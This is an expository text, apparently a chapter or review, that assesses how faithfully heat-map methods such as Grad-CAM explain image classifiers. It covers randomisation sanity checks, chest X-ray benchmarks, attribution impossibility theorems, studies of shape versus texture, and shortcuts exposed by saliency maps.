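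Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test. Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in every layer of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and the pictures still showed the outline of the bird. They compare these methods to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network. An edge detector's output for a photograph of a bird also looks like a convincing explanation of the label "bird", because people expect the evidence to be at the bird's edges.

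Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Grad-CAM's maps changed as the researchers scrambled the weights, and they broke up into more disconnected patches when the network had learned from shuffled labels. The paper's measurements are less clear-cut than its summary. It measured similarity partly with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the local brightness, contrast and pattern of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed, probably because Grad-CAM's maps are so smooth that any two of them look fairly similar.

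*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) used a better threshold in a study of chest X-rays. For each method, the threshold was the average SSIM between the trained network's maps for different patients. A method passed if scrambling the network changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient would on average. Grad-CAM passed on both X-ray datasets. Guided Backpropagation did too, which contradicts the earlier result.

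### Objections to the scrambling tests

The contradiction may come from the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests with pictures that contained more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, produced different maps for trained and random networks, and passed, as did plain gradients. When a picture has a single object on a plain background, a map of the edges may look almost the same as a map of the evidence. A method can then appear insensitive to the network because there is nothing else in the picture to highlight.

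Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the parameter test also rewards noise. The part of SSIM that compares patterns is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of two maps within a small patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and the fraction is tiny. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore pass with one of the best possible scores. Noise can improve the scores of real methods too, since gradients at the pixels of a deep network look much like noise.

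Scrambling also changes a network less than one might expect. Many networks, including ResNets, have connections that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the new class scores still correlated with the old ones. A faithful map should then change only a little, and it would do worse on the test as a result. Even when the top layers of a VGG-16 are completely random, the layers below still respond strongly to a face and weakly to the smooth surface of a lake. The lake will therefore have little effect on any classifier built on those layers, so a good map should leave it dark both before and after scrambling.

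These effects help explain why the tests conflict. Guided Backpropagation did badly when Binder and colleagues scrambled the network's weights, but it clearly beat three gradient-based methods when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output. Both tests put the network in an unnatural situation, with random weights in one case and blurred patches in the other, so neither is conclusive. The researchers object to ranking methods by how much their maps change when the weights are scrambled, though they don't dispute that a good map should depend on those weights.

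### Why a pass proves little

A clear failure on this test shows that a method can't explain the network, because its maps don't respond to the network's weights. A pass shows only that the weights have some effect on the map. In the small example above, suppose we replace the weights 4, 0, 0 and 0 with the random values 1, −2, 3 and −6. Their mean is −1, so the ReLU removes everything and Grad-CAM's map goes blank. The map has changed completely, so Grad-CAM gets a perfect result on the test, even though its original map highlighted a cell that the network ignored.

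On real networks, Grad-CAM passed the tests of Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, but in 2024 it highlighted the part of the image that the masked VGG-16 couldn't use. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the parameter test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet.

Some researchers still treat passing the parameter test as evidence that a map shows what the network used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to HiT, an image classifier that produces its own map of important patches. The maps from before and after the parameters were scrambled had little in common, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That may be true of HiT, but the test can't show it, because two maps of random dots would also have had little in common.

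### Overlap with the object

In the most common check, researchers outline the object and measure how much the highlight overlaps it, often by intersection over union. The overlap depends both on whether the network used the object and on whether the map shows what the network used, so a high overlap is not enough to show that the map is right.

A faithful map overlaps little with the object if the network relied on the surroundings, like the water around the duck. A map that spreads to whatever is most active in the picture may still cover the object. Draelos and Carin conclude that researchers should never use overlap to judge whether an explanation is correct. Asking people how well a map fits the object has the same fault, since they are estimating the overlap by eye.

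In Draelos and Carin's tests on photographs, where the locations the networks used are known, overlap ranked Grad-CAM above HiResCAM on both networks, which is the wrong order. Averaged over all images, the overlap for the ResNet was 31.8% with Grad-CAM and 29.1% with HiResCAM. For the DenseNet it was 29.4% and 28.9%. The differences are small, but careless settings don't explain them, because Draelos and Carin had chosen the best threshold for each method and class.

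The masked VGG-16 gave evidence about eight methods without a proof for any of them, so Draelos and Carin overstate a little when they say that the only way to know whether a method is faithful to a type of network is to prove it. But such experiments are better at exposing errors than at ruling them out. HiResCAM's zero on the masked network shows that it ignores cells with no connection to the score, but not that it ranks the remaining cells correctly, which isn't guaranteed for a network with three fully connected layers.

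If a map is known to be faithful, its overlap with the object is a useful measure of the network. Draelos and Carin take the low overlap of the HiResCAM maps as a sign that their networks made some use of the background. This is possible, but overlap would also be low for a network that recognised dogs by their heads alone, or one whose grid was too coarse to follow a bicycle frame. Measuring how much of the highlight lies outside the object would separate these cases better.

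### Comparisons with marks on chest X-rays

Medical researchers rely heavily on overlap because specialists can mark where a disease is visible. Arun and colleagues tested eight kinds of heat map on two public image collections, one for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one for pneumonia. They trained classifiers only to predict whether the disease was present, then compared the maps with the marked areas.

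The researchers scored each heat map by the area under the precision-recall curve, which treats the map as a guess about which pixels lie inside the marked area. At any brightness threshold, precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marked area, and recall is the share of the marked area that is highlighted. The score combines the two over all thresholds, and a perfect map scores 1. As a baseline, the researchers averaged all the marked areas in the training and validation images into one fixed map and used it for every patient. They also trained networks on the marked areas, a U-Net for pneumothorax and a RetinaNet for pneumonia.

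| Map | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat map (smoothed integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Fixed average of the marked areas | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat map (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on the marked areas | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI, which builds its map from whole regions of the image instead of single pixels, was the only method to beat the fixed average. Grad-CAM was statistically level with the average for pneumothorax and worse for pneumonia. A doctor looking for pneumonia would have done better with a picture of where pneumonia usually appears than with a Grad-CAM map of the patient's own X-ray. The table is for Inception v3, which normally ends in global average pooling, so the averaging fault probably doesn't explain Grad-CAM's results.

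Arun and colleagues recommend that users who want to know where disease is use a network trained to locate it. Their evidence strongly supports that advice, but it is much weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the classifier, as they partly acknowledge. Doctors treat a pneumothorax by inserting a tube into the chest, and much of the tube may lie outside the marked area. If a classifier had learned to detect the tube, a faithful map would score badly. Similarly, an X-ray taken with a portable machine, which suggests that the patient is already in hospital, might raise the classifier's score for pneumonia without any visible sign inside the marked area.

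Other results from the same study show that a map's overlap with the marked areas is only loosely related to how much the map depends on the network. XRAI located both diseases best, but it failed the parameter test on both collections. With two of the smoothed methods, maps from a network with random weights matched the marked areas of pneumonia better than maps from the trained network did.

Arun and colleagues also trained Inception v3 twice on the same data and compared the maps from the two copies. They set an SSIM of 0.5 as the minimum for a pass, which Grad-CAM reached for pneumonia but not for pneumothorax. This is hard to interpret as a test of the maps, because two copies can agree on the diagnosis while relying on different evidence, in which case faithful maps ought to differ. Still, a hospital that retrains a classifier may find that the heat maps change even if the accuracy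 stays the same.

A larger comparison with radiologists came to a similar conclusion. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), by Saporta, Gui and colleagues, tested seven methods on ten conditions common in chest X-rays. According to the trade journalist Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, all seven consistently did worse than radiologists. Grad-CAM's gap was largest for conditions that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a coarse grid. Its maps also located a condition better when the classifier was more confident. Perhaps the classifier was more confident when it detected the disease itself than when it had to rely on indirect signs, but a correlation can't establish that.

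Records of where radiologists look are also a flawed standard because, as *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) notes, radiologists tend to look at the central parts of an X-ray. A map that concentrates on the centre therefore scores well whatever the image contains, just as a central blob does with ImageNet photographs. Any such comparison needs a fixed map as a baseline, and many published comparisons lack one.

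Studies that present a new medical classifier often support their heat maps with overlap scores or expert approval. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average intersection over union of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 images. That is high for such a coarse method and suggests that the maps are useful for finding tumours. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from a chest X-ray classifier, gave them an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5, and judged that 95% matched the expected region at least partly. All 100 came from images that the network had classified correctly, so the review gives little evidence of how the maps look when the network is wrong. The clinicians also found that nine of the maps highlighted visible artefacts. A developer could learn more from these nine than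 from the majority that looked plausible, by covering each artefact and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

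## Why can a heat map not say which feature the network used?

A class activation map can give the exact amount each cell added to the class score, as CAM does for the cells of the last layer. Even then, it does not show what the network detected in the bright cells. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge this in the Grad-CAM paper. Their map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog, but they write that it is "unclear from the coarse heatmap why the network predicts this particular instance" as a tiger cat.

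Low resolution is only part of the reason a heat map cannot show which feature the network used. Information is also lost when the method adds up the channels, when several properties share one region of the image, and when a reader generalises from a single decision.

### Adding up the channels

Take two networks, P and Q, that each have one channel for stripes and one for pointed ears. In a photograph of a cat, the stripes and the ears fall in the same cell, so the two channels produce the same feature map:

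$$A^{\text{stripes}} = A^{\text{ears}} = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

For the class "tiger cat", P gives the stripe channel a weight of 1 and the ear channel a weight of 0. Q does the opposite. The mean of each feature map is 5/4, so both networks give the class a score of 1.25. Their class activation maps are also the same:

$$1A^{\text{stripes}} + 0A^{\text{ears}} = 0A^{\text{stripes}} + 1A^{\text{ears}} = \begin{pmatrix}5 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

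Suppose someone paints out the stripes, so that the stripe channel drops to zero and the ear channel doesn't change. P's score falls to 0, while Q's stays at 1.25. Only P needs the stripes, but the two heat maps don't show this. Both maps are correct, because in both networks all the evidence came from the top-left cell. The networks differed in the products before the addition, which were 5 and 0 for P, and 0 and 5 for Q.

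The same thing happens with any number of channels. If a layer has $K$ channels with fixed weights $w_k$, none of them zero, then the heat $m$ at one cell is

$$m = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the activity of channel $k$ there. This is one equation with $K$ unknowns, so the activities can vary in $K-1$ independent directions without changing the heat. With two channels that both have a weight of 1, a heat of 5 could come from activities of 5 and 0, 0 and 5, or 2 and 3. VGG-16 has 512 channels in its last convolutional layer, which leaves 511 directions. Over the whole grid, the addition reduces about 100,000 numbers to 196.

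The practical loss is smaller than these counts suggest, because channels tend to be active in groups and photographs produce only a small fraction of the possible combinations. The example also depends on the stripes and the ears sharing a cell. If the stripes were on the cat's flank, at the bottom right, the maps of P and Q would differ, and a reader could tell the networks apart. But late layers have few cells, and each one depends on a wide area of the image, so features often share a cell.

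Anyone who has the network can list each channel's contribution separately instead of adding them up. This recovers the numbers lost in the sum, but someone still has to find out what each channel responds to. Concept methods start from this point. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an ordinary attribution map as many of the network's internal processes laid on top of one another.

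### Several properties in one place

A map of a single channel can be ambiguous too, because any patch of an image has several properties. A patch of tiger-cat fur has a colour, a contrast between light and dark, and lines with a certain width and direction. A channel that is active there might respond to any of these or to a combination.

Achtibat and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which produces a much finer map than Grad-CAM by passing the class score back through the network and dividing it among the pixels. For a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a woodpecker, the most relevant pixels were on the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The map could not show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered, or how much they mattered compared with the feathers. The maps almost always highlighted the head or upper body, whatever the species, so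 the location did little to explain how the network distinguished one bird from another.

Another of their examples uses a network that estimates age from a face. The maps highlight the area around the eyes for a small child, a person of about 30 and a person over 60. All three have eyes in the same place, so the network must be judging age by how the eyes look. Similarly, if a map highlights the head for a network that classifies doctors and nurses, the network could be using the face or the hairstyle.

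Maps for different classes can also look almost the same, as do two maps of a dog photograph in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018), one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Rudin argues that knowing which part of an image affects a network's output doesn't tell anyone what the network does with that part. A reader who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing, and Rudin criticises the habit of publishing maps only for the correct class.

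The figure's "attention maps" are not Grad-CAM maps, so the example doesn't show how often Grad-CAM would produce the same result. But the same result is possible with Grad-CAM. If only one channel is active, with a weight of 3 for the husky and 0.3 for the flute, the two class activation maps have the same pattern, and the husky map is ten times as strong. Once the software rescales each map to its own maximum, the pictures are identical.

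### From one decision to a general rule

A map can show only features that are present in the image. Suppose a third network, R, gives stripes a weight of 1 and pointed ears a weight of 100. In a photograph where a hat hides the cat's ears, the ear channel is zero everywhere, so R produces the same map and score as P. For a plain grey cat whose ears have an activity of 5 in one cell, P's score is 0 and R's is 125, a difference that a reader could not have predicted from the first photograph's map.

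The difficulty is greater in networks with several layers after the feature maps, because a channel's effect can change sign from one image to the next. Clustering the heat maps of many images can show that the highlight repeatedly falls on the same kind of place, but not which property the network detected there.

### Texture or shape?

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the texture of the fur and the outline of the cat are in nearly the same place. So a heat map that highlights the cat is compatible with a network that recognises fur, one that recognises the shape of a cat, and one that needs both.

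Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. They made these images with style transfer, which keeps the layout of one picture and adjusts its surface patterns to match the statistics of a second. For an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, and its top three classes included no kind of cat.

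The researchers made 1,280 such images from 16 categories and showed them to four networks and to human volunteers. The table covers only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Viewer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

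They then trained another ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which style transfer had given every photograph the surface patterns of a random painting. Texture no longer predicted the label, and this network's share of shape answers was 81%, compared with 22% for the first network. So the same architecture can learn to favour either cue, depending on its training images. On a normal photograph of a cat, correct maps from the two networks might both cover the cat, even though the networks favour different cues.

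For several years, many researchers took these results to mean that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in a cue-conflict image usually fills the background as well as the object, so a network that averages over positions receives more evidence for the texture than for the shape. The transferred textures also include colours and pieces of outline. The human volunteers answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

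Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, also object to the score itself. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% gets a shape share of 80%, and so does one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. The test also considers only a few categories, so if a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test may count the answer as "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all of ImageNet's classes, networks trained on ImageNet identified the shape in only 4% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21%. The original percentages therefore describe a preference among answers that the networks rarely gave when all classes were allowed.

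Burgert and colleagues weakened one property at a time instead of putting properties in conflict. They did this in 800 ordinary photographs and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid of squares and shuffled them, using a 3×3 grid to disrupt the overall outline and a 6×6 grid to disrupt the shapes of parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but tends to preserve edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale.

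| Viewer | Outline shuffled | Parts shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images and captions | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling the parts reduced accuracy by far the most, so Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. But the operations differ in strength, which weakens this conclusion. By the paper's measures, this kind of smoothing leaves about 52% of an image's texture, while shuffling a 6×6 grid leaves about 18% of its shape. Shuffling may have reduced accuracy more simply because it removed more information.

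Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They describe each image by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculate how well these separate the 16 categories. Separability, $J$, is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within categories. The damage from an operation is then

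$$\mathrm{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{altered}}}{J_{\text{original}}}$$

where SDI stands for semantic degradation index. If $J$ falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the index is 0.25. They weakened texture by blurring the image and shape by bending it out of place, at many strengths, and compared the two where the index was similar. All five convolutional networks kept less accuracy under blurring, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

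The matching may not have caused the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the operations, and four of the five networks already did worse under blurring in a pilot test with one fixed setting for each operation. Blurring also softens outlines, so some of its effect may come from changes to shape. The index depends on the chosen measurements, and the researchers fitted the category-separating space to the same 800 images they used to calculate the original separability. With up to 512 numbers per image, this probably makes the original images look better separated than they are.

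So researchers have not settled whether standard convolutional networks depend more on texture or on shape, and the answer may depend on how they define and remove each. Both suppression studies found that networks trained on ImageNet depend less on colour than on shape or texture. But with the same method, Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images often depended heavily on colour, and that networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs.

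These experiments compare a network's outputs for two images that differ, as far as researchers can manage, in only one property. A heat map can't provide this comparison because it comes from a single image in which all the properties are present together. The experiments also average over hundreds of images, so they describe what a network tends to do. Critics mostly question whether the change to the image altered only the intended property, and better-designed images can reduce that problem.

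### What the impossibility theorems cover

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some attribution methods can do no better than guessing at predicting how a model's output would change if one input feature changed. This limit applies to methods with two common properties, unless the user knows more about the model.

The first property is completeness. The attributions must add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output over a baseline, which is a set of reference inputs or a single one such as a black image:

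$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\,f(X)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input and $\mu$ is the baseline. The second property is linearity. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution must equal the attribution that feature would get from its own function alone. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

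A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the feature be the strength of the orange in a cat's coat, with a baseline of 0 and a value of 1 in the photograph. Compare two models:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases}3x & \text{if } x \le 0.5\\ 2 - x & \text{if } x > 0.5\end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 for the photograph, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for each. But making the coat slightly more orange raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The attribution depends on the total change in output from the baseline, so it does not show how the output responds to small changes near the photograph, which was the question.

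The theorem extends this to many features. Suppose a user must choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input, for example "rises with this feature" and "falls with it". Let Spec be the user's lowest probability of a right answer among models that fit the first description, and Sens the lowest among models that fit the second. If the user sees only the output of a complete and linear method, then

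$$\mathrm{Spec} \le 1 - \mathrm{Sens}$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof needs two assumptions. The first is that the baseline includes values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image does. The second is that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line pieces outside it. ReLU networks usually meet this second assumption, but models that are only weighted sums don't.

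The theorems do not apply to CAM. If we treat the feature-map values as the inputs, with a baseline of all zeros, CAM divides up the score completely and linearly. But only an average and one layer of weights separate these values from the score, so the theorems' richness assumption fails. In this setting, the sign of a channel's weight correctly predicts whether more activity in that channel would raise the score. The heat map loses this information because CAM adds up the channels, which is a simpler problem than the one in the theorems.

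The theorems usually don't apply to Grad-CAM either, in its case because it isn't complete. In the earlier example with two hidden units, its map added up to 6 although the score was 3. This doesn't make Grad-CAM any more reliable, because an incomplete method can still mislead. The Shapley values of channels that Jung and Oh estimated are complete and linear, so the theorems could apply to them in a network such as VGG-16, where several layers follow the feature maps.

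The inequality concerns the worst case among all possible models, and training might produce only well-behaved ones. But Bilodeau and colleagues also show that, for a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They tested trained networks too, and on images, SHAP, integrated gradients and three simpler methods, including plain gradients, all performed close to random guessing. The features in that test were individual pixels, so it is only indirect evidence about features such as stripes, which are patterns across many pixels.

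The researchers recommend deciding first what one wants to know about the model, then running it repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer that question.

### Contrasting similar classes

The map may fail only because it explains the wrong number, the score for a single class. When a network chooses between two similar birds, the score for one includes everything the two have in common. *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a photograph of a Blue Grosbeak. The Grad-CAM map for Blue Grosbeak is nearly identical to the map for Grandala, another blue bird, because the blue body raises both scores. According to the paper, the main visible difference is the colour of the wings.

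Finer-CAM therefore explains the difference between two class scores. For class $c$ and a similar class $d$, it uses the channel weights

$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma\,\alpha^d_k$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the comparison. With $\gamma = 0$ the result is plain Grad-CAM, and the researchers normally use 0.6 and average the weights over the three most similar classes. In the example, the highlight moves from the body to the wings, without a photograph of a Grandala.

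Zhang and colleagues covered the 5% of pixels that each map ranked highest. They measured how much the probability of the correct class fell, minus the fall for the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, this relative drop averaged 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM. Part of the gain comes from the choice of measure, which uses the same comparison as Finer-CAM. When they compared the correct class only with the network's fourth choice, the relative drop was again 0.174.

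The contrast is more informative than the ordinary map, but it still shows only a location. Suppose a network gives "tiger cat" a weight of 1 for stripes and 1 for pointed ears, and gives "Siamese cat" 0 and 1. In the photograph where both features share the top-left cell, the ordinary map for "tiger cat" has a 10 there. With $\gamma = 1$, the contrast leaves weights of 1 and 0, and the cell now has a 5. The subtraction has isolated the stripes, but this is visible only in the weights. The heat map shows the same bright cell as before, because rescaling hides the change from 10 to 5. The contrast changes the heat map only when the distinguishing feature lies in a different place.

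Zhang and colleagues try to link the highlighted region to a specific attribute. They use a published list to find the attributes that differ most between two species, such as having a crest. They then use CLIP, which can match images to text, to make a map for the attribute's name. If this map and the Finer-CAM map highlight the same region, they take this as a sign that the classifier recognises the attribute. The paper illustrates the check with two pairs of birds, and in the first the classifier's map is mainly on the crest.

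That is useful evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on the background. But a crest has a colour as well as a shape, and the classifier might use either. The two maps also aren't independent. The classifier is built on CLIP's image network, so both maps appear to add up the same feature maps with different weights.

### Changing the highlighted region

A more direct response is to use the heat map to decide where to experiment. If it highlights the cat's coat, one can recolour the coat, smooth out the stripes or change the outline of the ears, and run the network on each version. This would distinguish P from Q.

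*Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) automates a version of this for colour. An ordinary map for a stop sign, made by covering parts of the image, shows only that the area around the lettering mattered. The paper's method, MC-RISE, makes a separate map for each of several colours. For the stop sign, red near the edge contributed much more than the other colours. This separates the effect of colour from that of location, but it doesn't test the sign's octagonal outline or the letters.

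In such an experiment, the heat map shows only the location, and the evidence about the feature comes from the edit. The conclusion is therefore only as good as the edit, and most edits change more than one property. As measured by Burgert and colleagues, a Gaussian blur that removed 65% of the texture also removed about a third of the shape. Edits also share the weaknesses of Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM. The altered picture may look unlike the training data, and removing the stripes may barely change the network's output if the ears alone are enough to identify the animal.

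A single edit also can't establish a general rule, because another tiger cat might have its stripes in shadow. Editing many photographs in the same way gives a better answer, and is much like the suppression experiments on texture and shape.

### When the place is enough

A reader can sometimes find a fault from the location of the highlight alone, without knowing which feature the network used. For example, nothing about a watermark in the corner of a chest X-ray should affect the diagnosis. If a faithful heat map highlights the watermark, the developer knows the network has a fault, whether it responded to the shape of the letters or to their brightness.

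Even when the highlighted region seems to contain only one plausible feature, such as a single bright marker on a plain background, the map alone doesn't show that the network used it. That conclusion also depends on knowing what else the region contains and what a network could detect there. Invisible changes made VGG-16 label a dog and a cat "airliner", which suggests that people are not very good at judging this. A cell in a late layer can also respond to something outside its highlighted square. So even a single apparent candidate is worth testing by removing it from the image and checking that the score falls.

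Inferring the feature from the highlighted region is least reliable for the objects that classifiers most often have to recognise. A highlight on a bird, a face or a lung covers its colour, texture and outline, and the network could plausibly have used any of them. The feature it used can determine whether it will still work under different lighting, on a drawing, or with another hospital's scanner.

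## Do heat maps expose a shortcut the network has learned?

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training images but isn't what the task is about, such as a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one class. A network that relies on a shortcut can do well on new images from the same collection but fail on images from elsewhere. Developers often use heat maps to look for shortcuts, and the Grad-CAM paper reports a well-known success.

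### Doctors and nurses

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top results from an image search engine. In those results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network did well on validation images from the same source but less well on a test set that balanced men and women in both jobs. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors.

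The researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, keeping the number of images per class the same. The retrained network was more accurate on the test set, and its maps highlighted what the researchers considered the right regions.

The original maps showed only that the evidence came from the face and hair, so the researchers had to infer that the network was using gender. The errors, the skewed search results and the improvement after rebalancing make this inference convincing. A classifier that called every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right on 85.5% of such search results, if the two classes were the same size, and on 50% of the balanced test set.

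The researchers probably suspected this shortcut before they looked at any map, since they had balanced the test set by gender. The drop in accuracy had also shown that something was wrong. The maps helped confirm and narrow down their suspicion, which is easier than finding a shortcut nobody has thought of.

### Source tags on horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found an unsuspected shortcut, reported in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The researchers compared a neural network with an older type of classifier on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. The older classifier was based on Fisher vectors, which summarise an image's local patterns in a list of numbers. Both classifiers recognised horses accurately.

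The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, not Grad-CAM. The neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the other classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. The researchers say no one had noticed the tags in the collection of 9,963 images until then.

They confirmed the finding by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision for "horse" but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's output from "car" to "horse".

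### Clustering many maps

Inspecting thousands of heat maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort them. SpRAy makes a map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to the same size and shape, and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. Spectral clustering finds groups using the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the similarities between maps. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the groups are well separated. A person then inspects a few examples from each group.

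SpRAy sorted the heat maps for the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures into four groups. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures.

SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square images, so the software padded the borders of the photographs. Aeroplane pictures had sky at their edges, so their padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use this padding. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

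Clustering works best when a shortcut appears in the same part of each picture. The tag probably formed two groups because it ended up in different places after the software resized portrait and landscape maps to the same shape. A tag in a random position might not form a group.

*Salient ImageNet* (2021) sorts images by channel instead, which avoids this problem. It maps where a single channel is active in a set of images and asks people whether the channel responds to part of the object or to something spurious. Researchers can then corrupt the highlighted regions and measure how much a network's accuracy falls. The method still relies on people to recognise the shortcut.

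### Hospital markers in pneumonia X-rays

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University. The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Ranking the combined Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, so a network could score well by using the hospital as a shortcut.

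To find out whether a network could recognise the hospital, the researchers trained one to do only that. It identified 99.95% of the NIH X-rays. They then used CAM to see where the evidence was, applying softmax to the three hospitals' values in each cell of the 7×7 grid:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{\text{NIH}}(i,j)}}{e^{M_{\text{NIH}}(i,j)} + e^{M_{\text{Sinai}}(i,j)} + e^{M_{\text{Indiana}}(i,j)}}$$

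Here $M_c$ is the class activation map for hospital $c$, including the bias. The result is the probability of NIH that each cell would give by itself.

Some maps had a bright spot over a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark the patient's left or right side. But in 100 NIH X-rays, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells gave NIH a probability of at least 95%. To make the tokens stand out, the researchers had to subtract the other hospitals' maps and then the mean of the result. Most of the image identified the hospital, but a reader who saw only the final picture might conclude that covering the token would solve the problem. Some of the other cells may have responded to the token from a distance, since a cell in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image, but the researchers also suspect differences in scanning and image processing.

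Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays from those of its inpatient wards with 100% accuracy. When the researchers looked through the images, they found that the emergency X-rays had inverted colours and distinctive text. They had not noticed this before, although the inverted colours affected the whole picture.

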